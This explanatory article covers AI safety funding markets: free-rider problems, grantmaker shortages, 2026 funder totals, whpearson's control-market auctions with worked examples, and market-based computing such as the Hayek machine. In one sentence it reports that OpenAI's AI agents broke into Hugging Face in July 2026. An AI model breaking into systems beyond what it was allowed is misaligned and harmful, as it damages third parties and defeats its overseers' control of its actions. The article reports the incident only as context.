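# Control markets and public-good funding markets for AI safety work

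## Why might AI safety work need a market to coordinate it?

AI safety work is research, testing and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. AI companies do some of it. Grant-funded nonprofits and universities do much of the rest, and a few people at a handful of foundations decide who gets the grants.

Several writers have proposed that a market could do part of the work of coordinating AI safety. One proposal is the control market, in which people bid in an internal currency for the right to run part of an organisation. Other designs help funders split the cost of a project they all want, or reward the early backers of work that turns out well. All of these designs try to get around the problem that people can benefit from safety work without paying for it.

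### Why nobody pays for a good test

Suppose a nonprofit develops a reliable way to test whether an AI model can break into computer networks, and publishes the method. Nobody can realistically stop an AI developer from using it, and one developer's use doesn't make it less available to others. Economists call something with these two properties a public good.

A developer that can use the method for free has little reason to pay for it and would rather let others pay. If every developer free rides like this, the nonprofit can't cover its costs and there is no method to share.

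Prices also leave out externalities, which are benefits or harms to people outside a transaction. When a company sells access to a model, the price reflects what the customer gets and what the company spends, but not the damage to a third party whose network somebody attacks with the model's help. The company therefore has less reason to test the model than it would if it had to pay for that damage. The published test has a positive externality because, if it catches a dangerous model, it protects people who have never heard of the nonprofit and pay nothing for the test.

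Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI brought in two main outside organisations to analyse the breach. One was Redwood Research, which had received a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving in November 2025, as Smith reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that this kind of infrastructure would clearly not exist without philanthropic support.

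Donors therefore fund work that customers don't pay for, but donors can free ride on each other too. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they personally gain from it, and gives reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) as an example. Each person would rather pay a share than go without the good, but would prefer that the others pay for it.

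This can leave a project unfunded even when every funder wants it. Suppose a safety project costs $100,000 and ten funders each value it at $15,000, meaning that each would give up to that much to see it done. Together they value it at 10 × $15,000 = $150,000, which is $50,000 more than it costs. But no funder will pay for it alone, because they would spend $100,000 on something worth $15,000 to them and end up $85,000 worse off.

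If all ten funders split the cost equally, each pays $10,000 and comes out $5,000 ahead. But a funder who suspects that the other nine will go ahead regardless has a reason to stay out. The nine would pay about $11,111 each, still less than the $15,000 the project is worth to each of them, and the tenth would get the same benefit for free. Up to three funders can stay out, because the remaining seven can cover the cost at about $14,286 each and still come out $714 ahead. Six can't cover it without losing money, because the project is worth only $90,000 to them in total. Each funder therefore does best as one of the three who stay out, but if four try to do this, the project goes unfunded.

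Governments usually solve the free-rider problem by taxing people. Forethought's researchers had hoped that voluntary contracts could solve it without compulsion, at least in a future where very capable AI makes deals easy to strike and enforce, but they came to think the problem was "surprisingly hard to escape". They were also pessimistic about social pressure, which they expected to work best in communities of hundreds or thousands at most. There are far fewer large AI safety funders than that, so reputation may matter more among them than it would in Forethought's scenarios. Another voluntary approach is the assurance contract, which collects pledges only if enough are made.

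The calculation also assumes that each funder knows the project is worth $15,000, but finding that out is a large part of the work.

### Money, control and the people who hand out both

A safety project needs money and someone to decide how to use it, and these can come from different people. A donor can fund a project without directing it, and a research director can set the agenda for a team whose salaries someone else pays. A team that already has a million dollars may still need to decide whether to spend the next six months on tests for hacking or tests for deception, and more money wouldn't help it choose.

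At present the same people tend to settle both matters. Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years making grants at Coefficient Giving, described the job in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026). In the familiar version, the grantmaker reads a proposal, investigates it and, if it looks good, writes a recommendation for senior colleagues to approve. Along the way the grantmaker can change the project a good deal. Hazell mentions asking for a budget that expands one line of work and shrinks another, tying the second half of the money to milestones, and suggesting a hire that the applicant hadn't considered. Applicants can refuse, but that is awkward when the grantmaker is deciding on their salary.

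Grantmakers also start projects by describing one they think should exist and then looking for founders to run it. Coefficient did this publicly in September 2026 with *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to launch new safety initiatives on problems "that no one owns". A call for proposals falls between starting a project and waiting for applications. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which closed to applications on 23 October 2026, offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safe. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, and the foundation promised a first reply within four weeks and a decision within eight. It exercised much of its control through the call itself, which set out the kinds of project it wanted.

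All of this takes people who know the field well enough to judge whether a plan makes sense and whether the team can carry it out. Hazell argues that even the "obviously" good grants are obvious only to someone who has spent months in that part of the field, and that much of the job is making the case to a chief executive who hasn't. Early signs of promise can be faint. The programme that became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, was some students' side project when Coefficient gave it a first grant of $250,000 in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 each.

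In March 2026, Hazell guessed that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide direct funding for AI safety work, calling this a 20-minute, low-confidence estimate. If they had a billion dollars a year to direct, each would handle roughly $17 million to $33 million. Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected or wait too long, mainly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

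Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held that work back. But when the team looked for projects it had missed, it was somewhat surprised at how few were excellent and ready to start. If good projects are also scarce, sorting proposals faster solves only part of the problem, and someone still has to do the slower work of getting better proposals written.

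### How much money there is in late 2026

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), compiled around the middle of the year, gives rough totals for the main funders. Many of these totals are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
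| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

The rows add up to about $535 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026, though these totals may double-count money that one funder gives through another. The Longview figure is an extrapolation from the first half of the year. Coefficient also funds global health, animal welfare and other causes, and Smith reported in September that it was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes.

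The big funders of AI safety work have all funded it for a long time, except the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The compiler noted that AI's rising prominence had not yet brought in much safety funding from new donors.

Much larger sums depend on the share listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the offering closed the next day with gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI is still unlisted, and its listing has been delayed to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

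That $93.5 billion went almost entirely to Anthropic itself. The charitable money is in shares that the company, its employees and its founders already held or have promised. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes these commitments. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. About half of its employees take part in a donation programme, and the company matches the shares they pledge, at three to one for longer-serving staff. TechCrunch had estimated the commitments at $156 billion when the shares were at roughly $95. By the close on 23 November, the price had dropped to $87.64 and the total to about $144 billion. By 3 December, the shares were 45% above their offer price of $83, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which by the same arithmetic would put the total at almost $200 billion.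 It is hard to plan around a total that moves by $50 billion in under two weeks.

The seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their own equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's filing describes those pledges as voluntary and revocable. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some founders' shares may be restricted until that November. All of these totals cover charity in general, so the donors can spend the money on malaria nets or food banks, and nobody has published a reliable figure for the part that will go to AI safety.

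OpenAI's side is similar in scale. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake at about $220 billion in May. Berger estimated that if both companies went public and the new donors spent 10% of their assets a year, they would spend about $40 billion annually. The record of past fortunes gives some reason to expect less. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to "empty the safe" (KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

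Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, pointed out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted had got an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, and would have guessed higher if anything. Chen suspected that some established funders are also heavily exposed to AI, so they might not be able to replace the lost funding.

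### What a market might add

If giving grows several times over, foundations can try to hire several times as many grantmakers. Ransohoff argues for many more people to allocate the money and to build things with it. *The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace*, a reply to Ransohoff's essay, agrees that many more people are needed but disputes that the real question is whether enough compelling initiatives exist. It looks for an alternative to both traditional philanthropy and impact investing.

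Markets might help because knowledge about safety projects is scattered. A researcher may know that a rival team's results don't hold up, and an engineer at an AI company may know which tests the company would actually run. A grantmaker has to find these people and ask them, and they may have no reason to answer frankly. A market rewards them if they bid or trade on what they know and turn out to be right. Their bids also move a price, which a donor can see without knowing any of them.

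The other attraction of a market is that it tracks how well people choose projects. Hazell lists invisibility as a drawback of grantmaking, since a great grant leaves no public artefact for peers to judge. In a market, the money a person has to spend on later projects grows or shrinks depending on how good their past choices were. Impact certificates, which are tradable claims to the credit or later reward for a piece of work, rest on this idea.

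Scattered knowledge alone doesn't make a strong case for a market, because there are simpler ways to collect it. *We're building grantmaking AI public funding infrastructure* describes a website where experienced reviewers publish their favourite projects with explanations, so that a new donor with $500,000 can quickly find, say, 15 that several trusted people recommend. Such a site needs no prices, but it also doesn't penalise reviewers for being wrong. If markets have an advantage here, it is probably that they reward good judgement, which works only if someone can eventually tell which projects were good.

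The first, more basic doubt about the idea is that the people who benefit from AI safety work are mostly the general public, including people not yet born, and they aren't buying it. In an ordinary market, the buyer gets the benefit, so a baker who makes bad bread soon finds out from customers. Berger made a related point to Smith, saying that philanthropy's proper role is to support causes that lack both majority support and a "clear market constituency".

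Even with an auction or a trading platform, someone still has to create the demand, either by promising to pay for good results or by deciding what counts as one. The market will then supply whatever that person rewards. If donors are wrong about which safety research is useful, a well-run market will get them more of the wrong research, faster. In a control market, people create the demand by rating results afterwards, and the organisation turns their ratings into currency for the next round of bids.

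## How does a control market decide who runs a project?

The writer whpearson introduced the idea of a control market in a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI. The post argued that people who set up an organisation rarely design its control structure from theory and usually copy an existing one, such as a board of directors or a group of trustees. A control market might be better at keeping an organisation to its purpose, and whpearson suggested that shareholders could use one to steer a board or even a whole company. In a follow-up, *Call for participation*, whpearson sought people to help test the idea and asked whether they would be interested in an organisation focused on existential risk.

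### The rules

A control market has stakeholders and actors. Stakeholders know something about what the organisation should be doing, like the voters in a democracy or the people a charity helps. Actors work inside the organisation, want to run parts of it, and are assumed to be at least somewhat selfish. Each part that an actor can control is called a resource.

The simplest version has only one resource, and control of it goes round in a cycle:

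1. Actors make sealed bids for control of the resource over a set period, using an internal currency that whpearson named funge (short for "fungible", and rhyming with "sponge").
2. The highest bidder wins. In the second-price auction that whpearson favoured, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and that funge leaves circulation.
3. The winner runs the resource until the period ends.
4. Each stakeholder rates the results with a number. The organisation adds up the ratings and pays the winner that much new funge. This payment is the feedback.

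Then the next auction begins. whpearson describes this cycle as embedding reinforcement learning in an organisation. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding good results, so that it learns to repeat what earned the reward. In a control market the ratings are the reward, but results can improve even if no actor changes their behaviour, because control moves towards the actors who get good ratings. Programmers had already tried limited markets of this kind inside computer systems.

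When a reader asked how an existing organisation would fit the scheme, whpearson used the UK House of Commons as an example. The resource is a constituency's seat, the actors are MPs and people who want to be MPs, and the stakeholders are the voters. At present, voters give feedback by voting, and the candidate with the most votes takes the seat. In the simplest conversion, candidates would bid funge for the seat, and voters would later award funge based on how the MP had done. MPs could pay outsiders in funge for ideas that improved constituents' lives or, as whpearson admitted, at least made constituents think so. The outsiders could save up their funge and bid for seats. MPs could also pay one another for help in passing laws. All these trades and the bidding histories would be public.

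In this version, voters decide only how much funge the sitting MP takes into the next auction. The winner of that auction becomes the MP, and may be someone the voters have never heard of. Because the ratings are added up, an MP also receives more funge from a large constituency than from a small one with the same average rating. At an average of 3, 70,000 voters produce 210,000 funge and 20,000 voters produce 60,000. Bidders would presumably offer more for the larger seat, which would cancel much of the advantage.

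The organisation's goal is whatever earns good ratings, so nobody has to write it down. In the follow-up, whpearson compared this to voting, where the founder of a democracy can't say in advance what the voters will make it do. The founders still decide much of the goal when they choose the raters. For example, twenty engineers from AI companies would probably reward different safety research from twenty civil servants.

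### Seven requirements for feedback

Founders can't do much about what their stakeholders and actors are like, so whpearson concentrated on the feedback and listed seven things it should do.

| Feedback should... | In the simple version |
|---|---|
| count | Each rating changes the winner's pay a little |
| be easy to give | A stakeholder gives one number |
| work predictably | There are only a few rules to learn |
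| not hurt the organisation when it is negative | A low rating costs the actor funge and the organisation nothing |
| be about issues, not people | Stakeholders rate results afterwards and needn't know who was in charge |
| encourage actors to be realistic | Actors who expect too much of themselves bid too much and lose funge |
| leave nobody with too much power | One actor controls everything |

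whpearson thinks the simple version meets the first six criteria and fails the last, but is less sure about the fifth, because stakeholders who know who was in charge may rate a person they like more kindly. The fourth is an improvement on the usual way of complaining to a charity, which is to stop donating. That hurts all of the charity's work, even if the donor only wanted to change one small part of it.

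One stakeholder's feedback rarely changes who controls a project, just as one vote rarely decides an election. Lowering a rating from 4 to 1 takes 3 funge from the actor in charge, but control changes hands only if that loss leaves the actor unable to outbid a rival. A low rating does have a longer effect than a losing vote, because it reduces the actor's balance in every auction that follows.

To limit an actor's power, whpearson suggested dividing the organisation into several resources and barring any one actor from holding certain pairs, such as the budget and hiring, but didn't know how many resources would be enough. If each resource has its own ratings, each added resource also means more ratings for stakeholders to fill in.

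### A research team at auction

Suppose an AI safety institute auctions control of a research team every quarter. Each actor starts with 100 funge. At the end of the quarter, twenty stakeholders rate the team's work from 0 to 5, so the total feedback can range from 0 to 100.

A expects feedback of 60, which is an average rating of 3. B expects 45 and C expects 30, and each bids that amount. A wins and pays B's bid of 45, which leaves A with 55. The ratings come to 60, as A predicted, so A ends the quarter with 115.

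D now joins with 100 funge and bids 90. A bids 60 again, so D wins and pays 60. But D was overconfident, and the ratings come to only 40, which leaves D with 100 − 60 + 40 = 80. D wants to bid 90 again but has only 80. That still beats A's bid, but a second quarter like the first leaves D with 60. D can then at most match A's bid.

This is the incentive whpearson wanted. A winner gains the feedback minus the price, so A's 15 funge is the difference between what A achieved and what the runner-up expected to achieve. D lost 20 funge a quarter by promising more than D could deliver, and nobody at the institute had to notice D's overconfidence or confront D about it.

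Removing D took half a year, though, during which the team earned 40 a quarter when A could have earned 60. How long it takes depends on the starting balance. D loses 20 a quarter and can outbid A with any balance above 60, so a starting balance of 200 would have kept D in charge for seven quarters.

Smaller balances remove bad managers sooner but also remove good managers who are unlucky. Suppose A's quarterly feedback is equally likely to be 30 or 90, which still averages 60, and B and C are the only rivals. Each quarter at 30 lowers A's balance by 15. Four in a row would take it from 100 to 40, and B's bid of 45 would then win. There is a 1 in 16 chance of this happening in A's first year.

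Good forecasters don't always gain influence. C may be exactly right about earning 30, but a bid of 30 never wins, so C stays on 100. Underestimates also go undetected, because only the winner's forecast is compared with the ratings. If B would earn 80, B's bid of 45 keeps losing to A's 60, and the institute misses out on 20 a quarter without anyone finding out. An overconfident actor can also do well if they are good enough at the job. For example, someone who bids 90, pays 60 and earns 70 gains 10.

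The institute can also learn from the price. If the actors hear that the team is about to lose its computing budget, they will expect worse ratings and bid less, and the director will see the price fall. As whpearson pointed out, politicians tend to be optimistic about things like the economy. A bidder who talks that way and bids accordingly will lose funge.

### More funge every quarter

In the quarter A won, the institute took in 45 funge and issued 60. A, B and C had 300 funge in total at the start and 315 at the end. If A kept winning on the same terms, the total would reach 360 after a year, a rise of 20%.

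D's quarters instead shrink the supply by 20 funge each, because each removes 60 and issues 40. The supply grows whenever the winner earns more than the runner-up bid, so it grows when the control market is working well and shrinks when it is working badly.

The extra funge needn't raise prices at first, because B bids the 45 that B expects to earn, however much A has saved. The harm is that balances become unequal. After eight quarters of winning, A would have 220, and a newcomer's 100, which used to match everyone's balance, would be less than half of that. A manager with a large balance can also do a bad job for longer before running out.

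whpearson thought that inflation should be avoided and that it would be good to have some theory about how to do so. In the same post, whpearson complained that people who can inflate ordinary money devalue the effort that others have put in. In a control market, stakeholders can cause inflation by giving generous ratings.

One remedy would be to shrink every balance at the end of the quarter. Multiplying each by 300/315 brings the total back to 300 and leaves A with about 109.5 and B and C with about 95.2 each. Everyone keeps the same share of the total, but B and C each lose part of the 100 they were saving for a later bid.

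The institute could also pay out only what it takes in. This fails with a single team, because the winner would get the same 45 back whatever the ratings were, but it can work with two. Suppose the winners pay 45 and 35 and then get ratings of 60 and 40. The institute divides the 80 it collected in proportion to the ratings, so it pays them 48 and 32. Each winner's pay now also depends on how the other team did, which makes the feedback less predictable and gives each winner a reason to hope the other does badly.

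### Why honest bids win ordinary second-price auctions

So far the actors have bid exactly what they expected to earn. In an ordinary second-price auction, no bidder can do better than that.

Suppose a painting is worth $60 to a bidder who doesn't know what the others will offer. Their bid affects only whether they win, because the highest rival bid sets the price. If they bid $60 and the highest rival bid is $45, they get the painting for $45 and gain $15 in value.

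Offering $90 instead would change the result only if the highest rival bid were between $60 and $90. The bidder would then win at a loss, paying, say, $75 for a painting worth $60 to them. Offering $50 would change the result only if the highest rival bid were between $50 and $60. The bidder would then lose a painting they could have bought for, say, $55. So no other bid does better than $60, whatever the rivals bid.

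If winners paid their own bids, a bidder who offered the full $60 would gain nothing by winning, so they would offer less and try to guess the lowest bid that would still win. The second-price auction is also called a Vickrey auction, after the economist William Vickrey. *Price recursion is the rational theory of reward* mentions a computer version of the market that uses it.

The argument depends on the assumptions that bidders can pay what the item is worth to them, have other uses for the money they keep, and don't mind what a rival pays. Each of these is hard to rely on in a control market.

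### When funge buys only more control

An actor can't bid more funge than they have. If bad luck leaves A with 40, B wins by bidding 45, even though A would run the team better. Bidding all 40 is still A's best choice if this is the only auction, but when there are several, a limited balance can make honest bidding a mistake.

Suppose the institute auctions two teams in turn and pays feedback only at the end of the quarter. A has 100 funge and expects to earn 60 from the first team and 90 from the second. The best rival bid for each is 55. An honest bid of 60 wins the first team for 55 and gains A 5 funge, but it leaves A with 45, too little to win the second. If A skips the first team, it can win the second for 55 and gain 35. A should therefore bid low on the first team, so its bid no longer shows how much it expects to earn from that team.

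What the currency can buy matters even more. A bidder who saves $15 on a painting can spend it on dinner, but funge buys only control of resources, at least if nobody trades it for money. Actors therefore want funge only if they want to be in charge of something, and that desire gives them a reason to bid more than the feedback they expect.

Let f be the feedback an actor expects and p the price. Let c be the value they place on a quarter in charge for its own sake, and v the value they place on each funge. Winning is then worth c + v(f − p) to them, so the most they should pay is f + c/v. This equals f, the honest bid, only if c is zero. The honest bid is therefore right only for someone who doesn't care about running the team this quarter but expects to care later, because an actor who will never care has no use for funge, which makes v zero too and leaves them no reason to bid.

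Bidding extra for the sake of control does little harm if everyone wants control equally. If running the team for a quarter is worth 10 funge to each of A, B and C, they bid 70, 55 and 40. A still wins, but gains 5 funge instead of the 15 A would have gained if everyone had bid honestly. The harm is greater when some actors want control much more than others. D may have known that the ratings would come to 40, and bid 90 because running the team was worth another 50 funge to D. Every bid, rating and balance would be the same as in the original example, so the institute couldn't tell whether D wanted control or had overestimated the ratings.

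An actor who is about to leave has no use for leftover funge, so they may as well bid all of it. If the institute announces that it will close the market after a certain quarter, this applies to every actor at the last auction. The actor with the most funge then wins, regardless of what they expect to achieve with the team, and doesn't need good ratings afterwards.

Losing bidders can also have a reason to bid too high. If D has only 60 funge left, it can bid 59. A still wins, but pays 59 instead of the 45 that B bid, and so gains 1 funge rather than 15. This costs D nothing and leaves A with less to spend in the next auction. But if A stays out that quarter, D wins and has to pay 45 for a team that earns D only 40.

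A weaker version of whpearson's claim still holds. An actor whose ratings keep falling short of the price loses funge every quarter, whatever made them bid so high, and eventually can't outbid the others. This only works if rivals keep bidding and nobody tops up the actor's balance from outside. So a control market is probably better at removing poor managers than at finding the best one.

### Work that pays off after the quarter ends

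The simple version gives actors little reason to do work that benefits the project later, which is a problem for research. Suppose A could spend part of this quarter building a tool that would lower feedback by 10 points this quarter and raise it by 20 points next quarter, no matter who is running the team. The institute should want A to build it, since the net gain is 10 points.

If A builds the tool, A earns 50 this quarter and gains 5 after paying the usual 45. Next quarter A expects 80, but B can use the tool as well and now expects 65. A wins and pays 65, so B's higher bid cancels the tool's entire benefit to A, and A gains 15, the same as in a quarter without the tool. Over the two quarters A gains 20, but would have gained 30 by not building it.

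Stakeholders could prevent this by giving A credit for the tool straight away, if they understood what it would be worth. Longer periods of control would also help, because A could collect more of the benefit before the next auction, but they would keep D in charge for longer too. The institute could instead pay the price from each auction to the outgoing actor. If A builds the tool, the next price is 65 instead of 45, and A receives the extra 20. But funge would then never leave circulation, so inflation would get much worse.

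### How newcomers get their first funge

The institute initially gave everyone 100 funge, but whpearson's simple version has no such grant. Actors need funge to win a resource and need a resource to earn funge, so an actor with neither can't start. But whpearson thought lenders would probably appear, backing promising actors and expecting repayment with interest.

Suppose N has no funge but could earn 80 a quarter from the research team, more than A could. N borrows 65 at 10% interest a quarter, bids all of it and wins, paying A's bid of 60. With the 5 left over and 80 in feedback, N has 85, repays 71.5 and keeps 13.5. If N keeps borrowing just enough each quarter to bid 65, N will have about 63 funge after a year, enough to outbid A without a loan.

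If N earns only 40, N ends the first quarter with 45 and can't repay the 71.5. Even if the lender takes all 45, they lose 20 of the 65 they lent. Lenders therefore have to judge whether an untested person can run a research team, much as grantmakers do now. Unlike most grantmakers, they would lose something of their own if they judged badly. But they would also decide who gets to bid. A has little reason to lend to someone who would take the team away, so B and C, who aren't winning anyway, are more likely to lend. whpearson thought it was worth investigating whether such parties would become as poisonous and powerful as political parties are now.

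Newcomers could also earn funge by helping an actor. If A paid N 5 funge a quarter, a third of A's usual gain, N would need more than three years to save enough to outbid A. It may take even longer, because A has a reason not to fund a rival.

Giving everyone a starting balance is simpler and lets newcomers join immediately. But it adds to the inflation, and the institute has to verify newcomers' identities. Otherwise D, whose balance has fallen to 60, could return under another name with a new balance of 100 and run the team badly for another two quarters.

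### Is it only performance pay?

One reader of *Call for participation* thought whpearson had merely reinvented paying people according to performance metrics, "with a dash of prediction markets thrown in for spice", and said there was already a fair amount of literature on both.

The feedback step is performance pay, since better ratings earn more, but its purpose is to help decide who runs the team. In an ordinary bonus scheme, the institute's director might put A in charge, pay a bonus for the 60 points, and still decide who runs the team next quarter. In a control market, A has to pay B's bid of 45 before starting, so A gains only 15. Rivals can raise the amount A must pay by bidding more whenever they think they could do better. A's gain then helps A keep the team.

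The comparison with prediction markets is looser, because bidders in a control market forecast their own ratings and then spend three months trying to raise them, while most people in a prediction market can't influence the events they bet on.

The part missing from the reader's description is the auction of temporary control. *Economic DAO Governance* (Strnad, 2024) later proposed a series of such auctions for DAOs, which are organisations that run largely on blockchain software. Those auctions were also meant to move control to whoever had the most promising plan.

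The reader still had a point about the literature, because the known problems of performance pay also apply to control markets. Employees with a bonus scheme may chase the metric at the expense of the work, and actors would have the same reason to chase ratings. If a bonus goes to the wrong person, the director can appoint someone else for the next quarter. In whpearson's simple version, nobody can replace the actor, so dissatisfied stakeholders can only give low ratings and wait for the actor's funge to run out.

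## Have control markets worked anywhere?

The main evidence comes from computer programs. Since the 1980s, researchers have designed systems in which small programs bid for the right to act, pay one another and drop out when their money runs low. Some of these systems solved problems that rival methods couldn't. But a market is easier to run with programs than with people, and when whpearson tried to start a trial with human participants, no one volunteered.

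### Markets inside a computer

A computer's operating system usually divides memory and processor time among programs by fixed rules. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) proposed that programs buy and sell these resources instead. It called such a market an agoric system, from *agora*, the Greek word for a marketplace. Each program would pass its costs on to the programs it served, perhaps adding a royalty for its author, and the final user would pay for everything the job consumed.

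Suppose two jobs are competing for the faster of two machines. The urgent job would run almost as well on the slower machine, but the other job badly needs the fast one. A rule that prioritizes urgency would give the fast machine to the urgent job. In a market, the other job would bid very little for the slow machine, so the slow machine's price would fall until it was the better deal for the urgent job.

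*Markets and Computation* was mostly a proposal, but it described one auction that people had used. I. E. Sutherland had users of a shared computer submit written bids for blocks of time, paying in tokens they couldn't trade. This is close to whpearson's auction, because people bid an internal currency for temporary control of something. But users got tokens according to their priority, not how well they had used the computer before, so the auction didn't test the feedback step.

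### Paying whoever acted before

A market can also decide what a program does next. Rewards often come only after many steps, which makes it hard to tell which steps helped. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) traces one solution back to John Holland's 1985 bucket brigade, in which each rule pays the rule that acted before it.

Suppose one rule picks up a key, another unlocks a door, and a third walks through the door and earns a reward of 10. The walking rule bids 6 for its turn and pays that to the unlocking rule, which has already paid 4 to the key rule. The key rule makes money although its action earned no reward. If another rule can also walk through doors, it might bid 8, and the unlocking rule would earn more. A rule that jams the lock earns nothing, because no later rule will pay for a turn in front of a jammed door.

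Holland used this method in classifier systems, which are collections of simple if-then rules. Baum and Durdanovic (2000) report in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* that chains of more than a few rules rarely stayed stable. They attribute this to unclear ownership. Many rules were active at once and shared the reward, so a rule could gain by being active when the reward arrived, even if its action did harm. ZCS, a classifier system that Wilson published in 1994, chose the winning bidder by a lottery weighted by bid, so a rule that bid 40 against a rival's 60 would win 40% of the time.

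### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum tried to fix these problems with the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. He argued in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996) that the market price would come to estimate future reward, and that a new program could enter only if it was likely to do better than its direct competitors.

Baum and Durdanovic describe a later version in detail. Its agents are short programs, each with a balance of money. Before each auction, every agent computes the actions it would take and estimates the value of the resulting position. It bids that value, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and carries out its actions. It then collects any reward and receives the next winning bid. If the previous winner bids highest again, it pays itself, so keeping control costs it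 nothing.

Rich agents create altered copies of themselves, fund the copies from their own balances and take about a tenth of the copies' profits. The system deletes agents whose balance falls below their starting capital. Agents also pay a tiny tax on the computing they use.

One real example is from Rush Hour, a puzzle game in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let one out. On one puzzle, the winning bids in five auctions were 6.75, 7.37, 9.21, 13.74 and 13.85, and the reward was 13. The first agent paid 6.75 and received 7.37, so it gained 0.62. The next two gained 1.84 and 4.53. The last agent won both final auctions, so it paid 13.74 to the third agent and 13.85 to itself. It then collected the reward of 13, for a loss of 0.74. Before tax and profit shares, the agents together gained 6.25, which is the reward minus the opening bid.

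Paying outgoing actors in this way would worsen inflation in a control market. In the Hayek machine, however, some money leaves through the tax and through the opening bid on each puzzle, which nobody collects because the puzzle has no previous owner.

The main test was a version of blocks world, a standard puzzle in AI research. The system had to copy a stack of coloured blocks, using a matching set of blocks spread over three other stacks and moving one block at a time. It earned a reward only if it completed the copy and declared that it had finished. Copying a stack of 200 blocks took hundreds of agents acting in turn, each making tens of moves.

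After about a week of training on a 450 MHz processor, the best run solved almost 90% of the 200-block puzzles. Baum and Durdanovic also tried a neural network, which handled at most eight blocks, and genetic programming, which evolves whole programs without a market and handled only four or five. Both results came from an easier version of the task, in which the researchers signalled when the copy was complete.

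The agents also divided the work in a way nobody had designed. A few removed wrong blocks from the copy, about a thousand tried different ways of adding the right ones, and others declared the puzzle finished.

The 200-block result relied on an instruction, supplied by the researchers, that counts how many blocks are already correct. Without it, the Hayek machine reached about 50 blocks and the neural network four. Baum (1999), in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, reported that an earlier version could solve blocks-world problems of any size, but only with more help, in the form of simple features and rewards for partial progress.

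Results on other puzzles were weaker. The system solved 15 of the 40 Rush Hour puzzles across all its runs, but never more than nine in a single run. It unscrambled about half of a Rubik's cube and then stopped improving after a few days, because the next useful piece of code was too long to find by chance. A control market would have a similar limit, because it can only choose among plans that bidders have thought of.

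### What happened when the rules changed

Baum and Durdanovic thought the system worked because everything belonged to some agent, all trades were voluntary, and every payment went in full to another agent. Under those rules, an agent that trades sensibly can get richer only by helping to bring in more reward. They tested this explanation by breaking the rules.

When winners were chosen by lottery, as in ZCS, the system never solved more than six blocks, even with the hint, and made no progress on Rubik's cube. An owner could no longer keep control by outbidding the others, so a worse agent could take over at any point in the chain.

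The supply of money mattered just as much. When new agents started with outside money, or a bug let agents create some, they exploited the free money and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. The economy collapsed into essentially random agents when the tax took money out too quickly.

This is a warning for control markets, where starting balances and generous ratings create funge even if a project has achieved nothing. In the Hayek machine, existing agents pay for newcomers, much as lenders would in a control market, and only success on a puzzle brings in new money. If a control market had a loophole, people would probably find it faster than randomly altered programs did.

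### Second-price auctions in a chain

Winners in the Hayek machine pay their own bids, whereas whpearson preferred the second-price auction. Chang and colleagues studied second-price auctions among agents in a chain, where each agent bids the total reward that would follow from its action if the best agent won every later auction. They proved that these bids form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent can gain by changing its bid alone, and that the system as a whole then acts as well as it can.

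But there can also be bad equilibria, in which the worse agent stays in charge. Suppose winning is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, neither has a reason to change its bid, because the first wins and pays nothing, while the second would have to pay 100 to win.

It also matters how much the previous owner receives. If they get the full winning bid of 100, but the winner pays only the second-highest bid of 0, the sale creates 100 units of money. Chang and colleagues call the resulting distortion a market bubble. They saw it in a simple test where reaching a reward required repeated moves to the right, but the agent that moved left learned to outbid the agent that moved right.

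Passing back only the second-highest bid prevents the bubble but can pay the previous owner too little. The payment shrank at each step back along the chain, and agents learned to bid almost nothing. The researchers fixed this by giving every agent an identical twin. Twins value winning equally, so the two highest bids match and the full value passes back. An agent also can't safely overbid when its twin bids just below it. With twins, this version learned the task from the fewest attempts. In another test, it adapted faster than a single learner when the researchers moved the reward to a different goal.

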